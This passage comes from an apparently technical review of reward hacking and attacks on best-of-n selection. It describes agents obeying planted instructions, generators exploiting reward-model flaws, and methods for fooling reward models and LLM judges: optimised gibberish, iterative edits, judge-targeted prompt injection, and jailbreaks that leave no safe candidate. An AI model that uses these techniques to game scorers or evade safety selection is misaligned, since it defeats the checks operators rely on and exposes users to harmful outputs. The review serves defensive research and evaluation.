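Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, suggest changing the training data so that annotators can reject all the answers on offer. The reward then has a natural zero point:

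R(answer) = ln( P(annotator chooses the answer) / P(annotator rejects them all) )

A positive score means annotators are more likely to pick the answer than to reject everything. The system can now abstain by returning nothing, passing the request to a person or giving a standard refusal.

A fixed cutoff at zero isn't enough, though, because a larger pool gives bad answers more chances to exceed it by luck. Suppose that on difficult prompts 95% of single samples score below zero, and that most of the others are bad answers that scored high by luck. With 32 candidates, the chance that at least one scores above zero is 1 − 0.95^32, or 81%. To bring that back down to 5%, the operator has to raise the cutoff from the 95th percentile of scores to about the 99.8th. Rho and Lee's method raises the cutoff in this way as more samples are drawn.

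The test used a very small language model that was supposed to continue negative film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier supplied the true quality, and simulated choices replaced those of human annotators. As the pool grew from 1 to 32 candidates, the average quality of the winners improved, but the number of unacceptable winners that the reward model scored as acceptable rose from 104 to 210. With the rising cutoff and two rounds of 16 candidates, there were only 63 such winners, while average quality fell slightly, from 0.486 to 0.466 on a scale from −1 to 1.

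This is encouraging, but the test was narrow. Sentiment is much easier to judge than safety or truth, and the simulated annotators followed exactly the choice model that the method assumes. The cutoff limits how often bad answers pass by chance, but abstention can't catch a bad answer with an extremely high score because the cutoff depends on the reward model's own scores.

Filter-then-rank systems abstain when no candidate passes the filter, but this happens less often as the pool of candidates grows. Wachi and colleagues repeated their Beaver experiment with Google's ShieldGemma as the filter. The system abstained on 14.2% of requests with one candidate but only 1.3% with 256, while the unsafe share of the answers it returned rose from 12.1% to 14.8%. With the larger pool, the system answered requests it would otherwise have refused, and some of those answers were unsafe. An operator who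 wants abstention to remain effective therefore has to make the filter stricter as the pool grows.

### Relying less on the top score

If the highest scores are untrustworthy, the simplest remedy is to draw fewer candidates. Gui and colleagues propose checking a labelled sample of answers and capping the number of candidates wherever the top-ranked answers turn bad. In the six bad combinations from their test, the cap improved correctness by about 9 percentage points over always using 32 candidates. Across all 65 combinations, the average gain was less than one point because most needed no cap. The operator needs known right answers to run the check, and can't rely on it for pools larger than the one examined.

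Yano and colleagues propose a way to stop early without labels. Their method fits two bell curves to the scores, assumes that the curve with the higher mean contains the correct answers, and estimates n* from the fit. That assumption fails when a reward model scores wrong answers higher on average, so the method can't detect this worst case.

Another option is to keep the large pool but not always pick the highest-scoring candidate, which Khalaf and colleagues call hedging. In soft best-of-n, the system picks a candidate at random with probability proportional to e^(λr), where r is the candidate's score. A single wildly overrated answer is therefore less likely to be selected than in ordinary best-of-n. When λ is zero, every candidate has an equal chance, and as λ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-n. Khalaf and colleagues also propose drawing the number of candidates at random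 from a Poisson distribution, which leaves only one setting to tune.

One test used 60,000 responses to one prompt and a reward model whose scores were deliberately made wrong only for the top 5%. With λ set correctly, the average true reward was about 10% higher than with best-of-n once there were around 50 candidates. In another test, small reward models learned from the judgements of a larger one, which served as the truth, and a quarter of the training labels were flipped to imitate disagreement among annotators. Hedging kept true quality at its peak in the cases where it would otherwise have risen and then fallen.

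Choosing λ well requires a calibration sample with both true quality scores and reward model scores. The true scores could come from a more expensive judge, but then the chosen λ is only as good as that judge. That λ could also become outdated if the generator or users change. In some of the runs, the reward model's scores were inversely related to true quality throughout, and the best λ was zero, which means not using the reward model.

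Hedging has helped less in robotics. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested it on models that control robots, with a pool of 75 candidate actions scored for safety and progress on the task. Moderate hedging improved the results, but no single setting was best on both measures for every type of error. The paper calls this a modest mitigation.

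### Pessimistic selection

Pessimistic methods give a high score less weight when there is reason to doubt it. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, start from how fast the reward model's error can grow with the number of candidates, n. Let e be the model's root-mean-square error on ordinary samples. Best-of-n makes any answer at most n times as likely, so it raises the mean squared error by at most a factor of n, and the root-mean-square error by at most a factor of √n, to √n·e. Going from 16 to 64 candidates doubles that limit. Huang and colleagues prove that the loss in quality does grow at about this rate in some cases.

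Their alternative gives each candidate a weight of max(0, (r − c)/β), where r is its score and c is a cutoff that the algorithm sets so that the weights average 1. Candidates below the cutoff are never selected, and the chance of selecting any other candidate rises linearly with its score. This keeps the system from relying almost entirely on one extreme score. The operator chooses β, and a larger value spreads the selection across more candidates. For any fixed β, a guaranteed level of quality holds however many candidates the system draws.

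That guarantee is limited because the best β depends on the reward model's error and on how well the generator covers good answers, and operators seldom know either. These two quantities also limit what any selection method can guarantee, so extra computation won't make up for a reward model that is badly wrong or a generator that hardly ever writes a good answer.

Yu and colleagues argue that this approach is also too conservative, because it holds back every unusual answer whether or not its score is wrong. They instead penalise each answer individually, using a small network trained to predict the reward model's internal activity on typical answers. A large prediction error means the answer is probably unlike those the reward model can judge, so the system lowers the answer's score in proportion to the error. With this penalty, accuracy on the school maths problems peaked at 82.6% and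 was still 81.1% with 512 candidates.

On the difficult reasoning tasks, the penalised score still fell from 18.5% to 11.0%. Ignoring the reward model and choosing the most typical answer did much better, at about 22%. The reward model was evidently doing harm on these tasks, and the penalty only partly offset it. The penalty also wouldn't help much against a wrong answer that looks ordinary, and someone trying to fool the selector could aim to write one.

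Wachi and colleagues apply Huang's weighting after a safety filter. Let κ be the unsafe share among candidates that pass, and let C measure how strongly the method concentrates on particular candidates, where 1 means that it picks among them at random. They prove that the unsafe share of returned answers is at most:

κ + √( (C − 1)·κ·(1 − κ) )

This bound doesn't depend on n, which is an advantage over ordinary filter-then-rank, but it can be quite loose. With κ at 1% and C at 2, it allows an unsafe rate of up to 11%. In the toy simulation, the bound was about 34%, while the measured rate never exceeded 2.4%.

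The pessimistic method also can't identify which of the candidates that passed are unsafe, so it can't remove them. When the reward model ranks candidates well, the method can even do worse than taking the highest score. With Skywork as the reward model and 256 candidates, it returned unsafe answers 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for taking the highest score. Skywork's top scores went mostly to safe answers, and the pessimistic method gave those answers less weight.

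## Can text be made to score highly without being good?

The errors described so far appeared by chance in the generator's answers. An attacker who can submit any text to the reward model and read its score can search for errors deliberately. Researchers using this approach got leading reward models to score obvious nonsense above answers written by GPT-5.

### What a high benchmark score means

Developers usually compare reward models on benchmarks, which are collections of prompts with answers of known quality. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,865 prompts, most with one good answer and three bad ones. The reward model is right if it gives the good answer the highest score, so guessing would get 25%. The highest-scoring model in the paper, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 84.1% overall and scored 96.7% on the safety questions. These results are useful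 to an operator because they correlate strongly with how well a reward model does at best-of-n selection.

But the benchmark's answers are typical of what language models and people write, and an attacker looks for the exceptions. Suppose a reward model badly overrates one text in a million. A benchmark with 7,500 answers has less than a 1% chance of including such a text. An attacker who tries a million random texts has a 63% chance of finding at least one, and an attacker who uses each score to choose the next text may need far fewer attempts.

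Nobody can close this gap by testing every possible answer. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) tested every possible one-token answer to a question, which took about 128,000 scores for a reward model based on Llama 3 and 256,000 for one based on Gemma. Testing every two-token answer with the Llama vocabulary would take about 16 billion scores.

Reward models can also fail when nobody is searching for their weaknesses. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applied 28 kinds of change that shouldn't affect which answer is better, such as paraphrases, typos and extra spaces, to the first version of RewardBench, on which the best models scored at least 95%. In the maths questions, every correct answer had presented its result in one format and every wrong answer in another. Swapping the formats cut accuracy from above 95% to as low as 73%, which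 suggests that some of the original success came from recognising the format. Other changes pushed some models below chance. Wu and colleagues didn't design any of the changes for a particular model, and they expect targeted attacks to do more damage.

### Readable answers that fool one reward model

An attacker who searches automatically for bad answers with high scores needs a way to tell which answers are bad, and human judges would be too slow. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) uses a second reward model instead. Its method, Adv-RM, trains an attacking language model by reinforcement learning. This model gets the highest reward when the target reward model scores its answer above average and the second reward model scores it very low.

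Disagreement between reward models is a useful warning of a low-quality answer only when it is extreme. The researchers tested this in a simulation that treated a larger reward model's scores as the true quality. Among ordinary answers, the correlation between disagreement and quality was −0.05, so disagreement was useless as a warning. Among the attacker's answers, where disagreement was much larger, the correlation was −0.70.

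Bukharin and colleagues attacked three leading reward models, one from Skywork with 27 billion parameters and two from Nvidia's Nemotron family with 70 billion and 340 billion. An attack succeeded if the target preferred the attacker's answer to one that human judges, who did not know which method had produced which answer, considered better. The attack succeeded 100%, 83% and 79% of the time. Training a language model for too long on the target's scores succeeded only 18% to 24% of the time.

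Language-model judges gave similar results, except that with Llama 405B as the judge, the success rate against the 70-billion-parameter model was only 24%. The researchers think the attacks may fool language-model judges too, so the human figure of 83% is probably more accurate, though it comes from only about 50 comparisons.

Each target had a different weakness. The Skywork model gave high scores to answers that merely repeated the prompt, the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model penalized nonsense in the middle of a long text too little, and the 340-billion-parameter one favored answers without punctuation. Repeating the prompt is a more serious fault than omitting punctuation, because it leaves the user without an answer. The success rates don't reflect such differences, since they measure how often the target chose the worse answer, not how much worse it was.

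Attacks on one model mostly failed on the others. Attacks on the Skywork model transferred weakly, and none transferred between the two Nemotron models. These failures are weaker evidence against transfer than they appear, because the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model was the second reward model in the attacks on both of the others. Training steered those attackers towards answers that this model scored low, so their failure to raise its scores was part of the design. Only the attack on the 70-billion-parameter model, which used a different second model, is a fair test of transfer to the 340-billion one. An attacker who wanted transfer would look for text that several reward models all score highly. In attacks on model routers, strings built on open-source systems worked on some commercial ones.

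### Gibberish that outscores GPT-5

Adv-RM's attacker is a language model, so it mostly writes recognisable language. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, remove this restriction. In their method, TOMPA, a fixed substitution turns each token the attacker writes into another token before the reward model sees the text. The reward model therefore receives gibberish, and the attacker learns which gibberish scores highly. One version uses a random substitution, and the other looks up the attacker's token numbers in a different model's vocabulary. Neither version needs a second reward model, because the result is obviously a bad answer.

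The researchers mainly attacked the Skywork model that had come first on RewardBench 2, but they also attacked a sister model based on Qwen. They tested each attack on 100 prompts, with eight texts per prompt, and counted a text as a success if it outscored GPT-5's answer to the same prompt.

| Text scored | Llama-based model: average score | Texts that beat GPT-5 | Qwen-based model: average score | Texts that beat GPT-5 |
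|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | +17.48 | | +8.12 | |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% | −7.94 | 1% |
| TOMPA, other model's vocabulary | +33.64 | 97.6% | +16.86 | 97.9% |
| TOMPA, random substitution | +43.78 | 100% | +14.81 | 92.9% |

The gibberish scored +43.78, which is 26.3 points above +17.48. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that lead means odds of more than 200 billion to one that a rater would prefer the gibberish.

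The random-token control rules out the simplest explanation, that the reward model gives high scores to anything unlike its training data. The model scores most nonsense well below a real answer, as it should. High-scoring nonsense is rare, and the attacker found it by following the scores. The change in scores during training supports this. Before training, the attacker's randomly substituted text averaged −18.15 on the Llama-based model and outscored GPT-5 about 1% of the time. The average then rose to +43.78, although the substitution stayed the same.

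The random-token control is imperfect because the successful texts repeat a few fragments many times, while random tokens hardly repeat at all. Heavy repetition might therefore explain part of the effect, but it can't be enough by itself. When Zhang and colleagues cut off the texts made with the other model's vocabulary at 1,792 tokens, the texts were still repetitive but averaged only about +7, compared with more than +30 at the full 2,048 tokens. A shorter limit on answers would have stopped these particular texts, but an attacker could train on shorter ones from the start, and nobody has reported how well that works.

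### Editing a bad answer until it wins

An attacker can also start from a bad answer and keep editing it until it outscores a good one. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, attacked a reward model with 3 billion parameters this way. At each step, their search scored 256 edited versions of the answer and kept the 16 highest-scoring. It stopped when a version outscored the good answer or after 512 steps, which took about 131,000 scores.

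Simple edits, such as typos and swapped words, succeeded on 93.3% of the bad answers. Replacing words with alternatives suggested by a language model succeeded on 99.3%. This took 49 steps on average, or about 12,000 scores from the reward model. A third method used the reward model's weights to choose the replacements and succeeded on 95.3%, so having the weights didn't help much here.

These figures probably overstate the problem, because the researchers counted any edited answer that outscored the good one without checking that the edited answer was still bad. In one of their examples, the suggested replacements turned the end of a harmful answer into something like a refusal, which arguably deserved a higher score.

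The same attacks again show that a benchmark score is a poor guide to robustness. Simple edits succeeded on 84% of bad answers with the 8-billion-parameter model that leads RewardBench 2, but on only 57% with a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family that scored lower on the benchmark, at 74.7%. Smaller models weren't consistently safer either, since a 1-billion-parameter version did about as badly as the largest.

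Resistance to one attack is poor evidence of resistance to another. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) had access to the weights of three process reward models, which score the steps of a solution. For each model, they built a string of 100 tokens to raise the scores of eight flawed maths solutions, then tested it on eight others. With the weakest model, the average score of the new solutions rose from 0.31 to 0.92. With a larger model from the same family, it rose only from 0.32 to 0.38, and with a Qwen model it fell slightly.

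The Qwen model resisted this attack, which had full access to its weights, but an attack that used only its scores succeeded. Tiwari and colleagues trained a small language model on those scores, and it soon got a perfect score by writing one plain English sentence that promised to solve the problem step by step, without solving it. The Qwen model had learned to penalise wrong steps, and the sentence didn't contain any.

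### Training on the attacks

The standard defense is adversarial training, in which the developer finds texts that fool the reward model, labels them as bad, and trains the model again with them. Adv-RM does this without human labels by pairing each attack with an ordinary answer that scored above average and marking the ordinary answer as better. Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 such pairs to the training data, retrained the reward model from scratch, and attacked it again. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked.

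The retrained model did no worse on ordinary answers, and its RewardBench score rose slightly, from 83.3% to 84.0%. It was also more useful for training, since a language model trained on its scores kept improving for two to three times as many steps as usual. Producing the retrained model took three times as much computing, 672 GPU-hours instead of 224. Adding more than about 1,000 attack pairs made the results worse, perhaps because the attacks were too similar.

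The retraining succeeded, but only against one attack. The retrained models had 8 billion parameters, so it is unclear how well retraining would work on the much larger models that Adv-RM had successfully attacked. Adv-RM also relies on disagreement between two reward models, so it misses text that both wrongly score highly, and the retraining doesn't cover such text. Zhang and colleagues leave adversarial training against TOMPA, which produces gibberish, to future work.

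Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, search for bad answers that a reward model scores too high and good answers that it scores too low. They generate each variant token by token, using the reward model's own scores as a guide. Retraining on variants of 5% of the data made the reward model less sensitive, on average, to padding, capital letters, repetition and misspellings, and its accuracy on unaltered answers held up. Pathmanathan and Huang don't claim a universal solution, and their test alterations came from another language model rather than a new search against the retrained model, so the tests show how it handles messy text rather than a determined attacker.

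Some of the reported gains are smaller than they seem. Wu and colleagues trained a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores. Changing difficult chat questions then lowered its accuracy by 8.7 percentage points, instead of 16.6. But about half of this improvement came from the model doing worse on the unchanged questions, where accuracy fell from 70.6% to 66.4%. On the changed questions, accuracy rose from 54.1% to 57.7%.

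*HARVE* (2026) repairs a reward model without retraining it. A reward model's last step typically multiplies the features it has computed from the text by a list of weights and adds up the results. The method compares good answers with matched answers that exploit known weaknesses, finds the directions in which their features differ, and removes those directions from the final weights. In tests on eight reward models, this improved robustness more than fine-tuning did, with no loss of general ability. The method needs only a few examples of each weakness, but an operator won't have any for an attack nobody has seen.

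Tamber and colleagues give the best evidence on how well adversarial training against one attack protects against others. They combined training on four kinds of changes: simple edits, replacements chosen using the model's weights, inserted sentences, and small changes to the numbers that represent each token inside the model.

| Attack on the reward model | Success before adversarial training | Success after |
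|---|---|---|
| Simple edits | 93.3% | 62.7% |
| Replacements chosen with the weights | 95.3% | 64.7% |
| Replacements suggested by a language model | 99.3% | 97.0% |
| An unrelated sentence added to a good answer raises its score | 2.33% | 0.03% |

The training had little effect on the one attack missing from the training mix. That attack also produces the most readable text and doesn't require access to model weights. Average accuracy on ordinary comparisons fell only slightly after training, from 63.3% to 62.9%.

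How effective a defence looks also depends on how hard the tester tries to break it. Tamber and colleagues showed this on a retriever, a model that scores documents for a search engine, rather than on a reward model. When the search for successful edits used about 8,000 scores per document, training the retriever against simple edits cut their success rate from 72% to 9%. With 16 times as many scores, the success rate was nearly 100% before training and 78% after, so someone who ran only the smaller test would have thought the problem almost solved. The exact numbers may not hold for reward models, but any attack success rate depends on the size of the search.

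Adversarial training mostly increases the number of scores an attacker needs. For the reward model, it raised the average length of a simple-edit search from 98 steps to 276, or from about 25,000 scores to 71,000, counting failed searches as 512 steps. This increase matters a great deal to an attacker who pays for each score, but much less to one with a private copy of the model. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (2026) similarly does not treat adversarial training alone as evidence of robustness, and studies what a varied, indexed archive of known failures can add.

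### Who could get this much access?

All of these attacks need either the reward model's weights or its scores for a great many texts that the attacker chose.

| Attack | Access needed | Size of the search |
|---|---|---|
| Adv-RM | Scores from the target and from a second reward model | About 190 GPU-hours to train the attacker |
| TOMPA | Scores from the target | 512 scores per training step |
| Simple edits, or replacements suggested by a language model | Scores from the target | Up to about 131,000 scores per answer |
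| Replacements chosen with the weights | Weights | Up to about 131,000 scores per answer |
| 100-token strings against process reward models | Weights | 1,000 rounds of optimisation on eight solutions |

Most operators have no reason to let users score text. A chatbot's users normally see only the chosen answer and can't submit answers for scoring. TOMPA's attacker would need 80,000 scores for one pass over its 10,000 training prompts, but an ordinary account on a system with a hidden selector would provide none.

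The exception is an operator who uses a public reward model. Anyone can download the Skywork models or the OpenHands critic and run the whole search in private. If the operator has deployed the model unchanged, the attacker only has to guess which one it is, and the top model on a public leaderboard is an obvious first guess. If the operator has retrained it on private data, the attack has to transfer to the retrained model, and there is little evidence on whether it would. Adv-RM's transfer tests had the flaw described above, and TOMPA trained a separate attacker for each target.

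An attacker with a perfect copy of the reward model still has to get the high-scoring text into the live candidate pool. A generator will almost never write 2,000 tokens of TOMPA's gibberish on its own, and best-of-n can multiply that tiny probability by at most n. The attacker therefore has to make the generator write the text, most obviously through the prompt.

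## Can a user's prompt make a bad output win the selection?

Zhang and colleagues could send their gibberish straight to the reward model, but a user of a live system controls only the prompt. That prompt must get the generator to produce at least one candidate of the kind the user wants, and get the selector to rank that candidate above all the others.

### How often a rare answer wins

Suppose that 2% of a generator's answers to some prompt have a feature, such as a confident false claim, that always earns the highest score from the reward model. If the system returns a single sample, the user sees such an answer 2% of the time. With best-of-64, the user sees one whenever at least one of the 64 samples has the feature, which happens about 73% of the time (1 − 0.98^64).

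Few features guarantee that an answer is selected, though. Suppose instead that the scores of ordinary answers follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and that the feature raises or lowers an answer's score by a fixed amount. The pool still has a 73% chance of containing an answer with the feature, but that answer now has to outscore about 63 others.

| Effect of the feature on the score | Chance that the user receives an answer with it, best-of-64 |
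|---|---|
| Lowers it by 1 | 0.1% |
| None | 2% |
| Raises it by 1 | 13% |
| Raises it by 2 | 38% |
| Raises it by 3 | 60% |
| Always wins | 73% |

Selection makes the feature about 15 times rarer than in a single sample if the scorer penalises it even moderately, and more than six times as common if the scorer rewards it by the same amount.

The prompt can also change how often the generator writes the feature. If a different wording raises the share of outputs with the feature from 2% to 10%, a feature worth only one point wins 48% of the time instead of 13%. That is more often than a two-point feature wins at 2%, so a user can greatly improve the odds by influencing the generator, without learning anything new about the reward model. The user can also send the request again. At 13% per request, five requests give an even chance of at least one success.

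Repeated sampling is a strong attack on ordinary generators. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, found that adding it to existing jailbreaks raised their success rates by up to 37% and made them up to 100 times more efficient. Many common prompt optimisation methods had little effect on how harmful the outputs were. But an attacker who samples a generator directly sees every output and needs only one to be harmful. In best-of-n, the operator pays for the extra samples and the user sees only the winner, so a larger pool helps the attacker only if the scorer tends to rank harmful answers above the others.

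### Four routes to a bad winner

Text in the prompt can affect the selection in four ways:

- It can steer the generator towards features that the scorer favours.
- It can address the scorer, which usually reads the prompt along with the answer.
- It can arrive inside a web page or document that the system retrieves, written by someone other than the user.
- It can shift the whole pool until no acceptable candidate remains, so that even a perfect scorer would have to return a bad answer or nothing.

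One prompt can combine several of these, but they need different kinds of access, and researchers have tested some far more thoroughly than others.

### Steering the generator towards what scores well

One leading reward model favoured answers without punctuation, and a user can try to exploit that bias simply by asking for an answer without punctuation. But the request applies to every candidate, so it doesn't change the ranking if all their scores rise by the same amount.

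The attacker has to find a feature that the scorer rewards and that only the bad candidates will have. For example, suppose a scorer gives higher scores to answers with detailed tables, and a user asks for a harmful answer as a table. The candidates that comply will contain a table, while the refusals will have no content to put in one. The request therefore raises the scores of the harmful answers but not those of the refusals.

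A trained model can find such wording automatically. *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* trained a language model to write preambles, short texts that come before the prompt, and rewarded it with an LLM judge's scores for the answers that followed. The model that wrote the answers stayed frozen, and nobody edited its answers. A user would have to do something similar, but the training needs the judge's scores, which most users never see. The preambles also only had to raise scores in general, which is easier than making a bad answer beat a good one from the same pool.

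A user can also ask for persuasive wording. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) found that adding persuasive language to incorrect maths solutions raised LLM judges' scores by up to 8% on average. Larger judges were not much more resistant, judges that compared two solutions were also susceptible, and instructions meant to counter the persuasion didn't remove the effect. An 8% increase won't make a terrible answer win, but it could decide the selection when the top candidates are nearly tied, as they were in many of the coding-agent pools described earlier.

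### Instructions aimed at the judge

Prompt injection means hiding an instruction in text that a language model should treat only as data. LLM judges are natural targets because they work by following instructions. A conventional reward model only turns text into a number, so it can't obey a command to prefer a certain answer. The command can still shift that number, though not necessarily in the direction the attacker wants. In an example from Tamber and colleagues, a reward model gave a proper refusal a higher score after they added an opening line to it that complied with an unrelated malicious instruction.

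In *Investigating the Vulnerability of LLM-as-a-Judge Architectures to Prompt-Injection Attacks*, Maloyan, Ashinov and Namiot (2025) report the best-controlled test of judges that choose between answers. They gave two small 3-billion-parameter judges pairs of chatbot answers that people had already compared. They then added a suffix to the answer they wanted to win, and counted a success when the judge switched its verdict to that answer.

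| Suffix | Success on Qwen2.5-3B | Success on Falcon3-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Random text of the same length | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| A successful suffix with its tokens shuffled | 2.8% | 3.1% |
| A plain request to choose this answer | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Optimised to make the judge's explanation favourable | 15.2% | 16.7% |
| JudgeDeceiver, an earlier optimised attack | 22.8% | 24.1% |
| Optimised to change the verdict itself | 31.2% | 32.4% |

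The first two rows are controls. They show that extra text alone rarely changes the verdict, and that a successful suffix loses most of its effect when its tokens are out of order. The strongest attack changes one token at a time to increase the gap between the judge's probability of picking the target answer and its probability of picking the other one. The attacker therefore needs the judge's weights, or at least its probability for each verdict.

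The 31% figure is not a reliable estimate of the risk to a live system, because judges with 3 billion parameters are very small and Maloyan and colleagues didn't test swapping the order of the two answers. LLM judges often favour an answer because of its position, a problem that Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026) discuss in their review *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*. An operator might therefore weaken the attack by shuffling the candidates.

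The bigger difference is that the researchers added the suffix to one answer themselves, which a user can't do. A user could ask the generator to end its answer with a certain string, and many generators would comply. But then most of the candidates, good and bad, would end with that string, and much of the advantage would cancel out.

A user's instructions can reach the judge more directly through the prompt, but few studies test this. *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2025) distinguishes between attackers who write the content being judged and attackers who tamper with the judge's own instructions, and reports that judges are not equally vulnerable to the two. A chatbot user does neither. The judge reads the user's message as the question, so the message can mention the answers but isn't part of any of them. An instruction in the message can change which candidate wins only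 if it describes the sort of answer the judge should prefer, because an instruction to give full marks would apply to every candidate and produce a tie.

Larger judges are also vulnerable. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), which draws partly on its author's earlier studies, reports results for five judges on four tasks. The most effective attack, an adaptive search, succeeded up to 73.8% of the time. Attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus succeeded less often, 25.3% to 45.7% of the time, but both models are old by now. Attacks developed on one open model worked on another 50.5% to 62.6% of the time, so an attacker may not need access to the operator's judge.

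Some of the highest success rates come from attacks on judges that score one answer at a time. In *Important You should give me full credits!* (2026), three kinds of injection against automatic graders succeeded 56.9% of the time on average, across five models and four datasets. Claude resisted most of them but remained vulnerable to the strongest. One attack uses a language model to revise the injection after each failure. It did worse than it usually does against chatbots, because a score gives almost none of the clues that a chatbot's reply gives about what went wrong. Users can't see a hidden selector's scores, so they would have even less feedback for revising an injection.

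Figures for single-answer grading probably overstate the danger to a selector that compares candidates. One study reviewed by Al Masoud and colleagues found that judges are easier to manipulate when they give absolute scores than when they compare answers. This gives operators a reason to use comparisons in the ranking step, but comparisons don't guarantee protection, given the 31% success rate of attacks on judges that use them.

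One of these studies, *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025), tried 15 attacks and 8 defences on various judges, then tested one in commercial use on PAI, Alibaba's AI platform. It found previously unreported weaknesses, which the researchers passed on to the company. None of the eight defences offered the best balance of robustness, accuracy and low cost.

### Text planted in retrieved material

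A third party who plants text in a web page can't see the user's conversation, but an AI agent can tailor the attack to that user. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) studies providers, such as businesses whose records an agent reads while helping a user choose among them. In its attack, a provider writes instructions for how the agent should treat it, and the agent adds reasons that suit the user, based on what it knows about them. The provider only needs to know public facts about itself. The paper builds on earlier work in which documents influenced which source or product a model recommended.

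In these attacks, a model chooses among documents or recommendations. If a system selects among finished answers instead, the planted text would have to influence enough of the candidates, and one of those would then have to rank first, either unaided or because the text also influenced the scorer. The text might influence both the candidates and the scorer if the selector reads the retrieved page.

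The first step doesn't happen often with recent models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which planted instructions succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% against Kimi K2. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 carried out the harmful action 1% to 3% of the time.

A low rate per sample is less reassuring when the system draws many samples. If each sample has a 3% chance of obeying the planted text, there is a 22% chance that at least one of eight independent samples will obey it. However, the competition's rates are averages over many different attacks. Some attacks may work nearly always and others never, in which case extra samples raise the risk less than this calculation suggests.

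An agent's harmful attempt may do damage without being selected, because the agent can send an email or delete a file before the selector compares the finished attempts. Unless the operator runs each attempt in isolation and applies only the winner's actions, the risk depends on the chance that at least one attempt obeys the harmful prompt, which a good scorer at the end doesn't reduce.

### Leaving the selector nothing good to choose

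The remaining route is to make nearly every candidate harmful, which requires no knowledge of the scorer. Suppose a generator refuses a harmful request half the time. With eight candidates, the chance that none is a refusal is 0.5^8, or 0.4%, so a reliable safety scorer can almost always select a safe answer. If a jailbreak prompt makes 99% of the answers harmful, the chance that all eight are harmful is 92%.

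*Less Diverse, Less Safe* (Nahin, Askari and colleagues, 2025) presents RefDiv, an automated attack based on this principle. The attacker knows the generator and the selection method but not the reward model. The attack starts with many variations of a harmful request and samples a pool of candidate answers for each. It keeps the most promising prompts, then recombines and edits them to make the next round. At first it favours prompts whose answers resemble agreement to help, and later those whose answers are most alike, measured by token entropy, which is low when the answers keep using the same few words.

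The researchers tested RefDiv on AdvBench, a collection of 520 harmful requests, and compared it mainly with AutoDAN, a similar automated jailbreak that ignores the diversity of the pool. PairRM, a general preference model, chose the winning output from each pool.

| Generator | Candidates | AutoDAN success | RefDiv success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 | 35.6% | 35.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 | 36.8% | 46.5% |
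| Llama 3.1 8B | 16 | 36.5% | 47.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 2 | 70.3% | 90.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 8 | 74.9% | 92.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 16 | 72.4% | 93.6% |

Both attacks succeeded at least 97% of the time on Qwen3 8B and Mistral 7B, regardless of pool size. RefDiv still succeeded 94.3% of the time on a larger generator, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama.

A larger pool evidently didn't help the operator. Nahin and colleagues conclude that low diversity is itself dangerous for systems that choose among candidates, but their results only partly support this. Eight identical refusals would be safe despite their low diversity. Low diversity is dangerous when the prompt has already pushed the generator towards harmful answers, because it removes the occasional refusal that a scorer could have picked. The Llama results fit this explanation, since RefDiv beat AutoDAN only when the pool had more than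 two candidates. On Gemma, RefDiv was already 20 points ahead with two candidates, so it may simply have been the better jailbreak there. The comparison also starts at two candidates, so it doesn't show how well the same prompts work without selection.

Changing the reward model helps to show whether an attack succeeds because every candidate is harmful or because the reward model picks a harmful candidate over a safer one. On Llama with eight candidates, RefDiv's success rate fell from 46.5% with PairRM to 27.0% and 30.1% with two safety-oriented scorers. RefDiv doesn't use the reward model when it searches for prompts, so PairRM must often have chosen a harmful answer when a safer one was available. On Qwen and Mistral, the attack succeeded at least 97% of the time with all three scorers, which suggests that those pools hardly ever contained a safe answer. On Gemma, it succeeded 95.6% of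 the time with one of the safety-oriented scorers, slightly more often than with PairRM.

An attacker doesn't necessarily need the target's own generator. Prompts developed on Llama 3.1 8B transferred best to commercial models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI's o3-mini was the most resistant, with a highest success rate of 34%. These results mainly show that the prompts transfer between generators.

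### Few tests cover the whole system

Few studies have tested this question completely. In a complete test, the attacker would control only the prompt, but would know which reward model the operator used and try to exploit its errors. A generator would write several candidate outputs, the reward model would choose one, and the researchers would compare that choice with a single sample.

RefDiv comes closest to showing that a prompt can do this, since the attacker changes only the prompt and the researchers measure what the system returns. But the attack works around the scorer rather than making it score outputs wrongly. Nahin and colleagues excluded attackers who know the reward model because they could optimise the prompt against its scores, which the paper calls a trivial attack. Such an attack may well be strong, but how strong is an open question. The attacker would still need to find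 wording that favours harmful candidates over safe ones, even though the generator writes something different each time.

Recent work on verifiers also doesn't test the full system, because the researchers wrote or edited the text being scored. Tiwari and colleagues optimised text against process reward models and gave it to them directly. *EST-PRM* (2026) altered 4,687 chains of reasoning in ways that shouldn't change whether they are correct, then measured how the scores of five public models changed. Two of the models reacted most to the position of the steps and two others to added steps, and the most accurate model on ordinary input was not always the most robust. The alterations were deliberately simple, and the paper leaves attacks that adapt to the model for later work. Both studies show which errors the reward models make, but not how often a prompt could lead a generator to exploit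 them.

### Ranking by safety as a defence against jailbreaks

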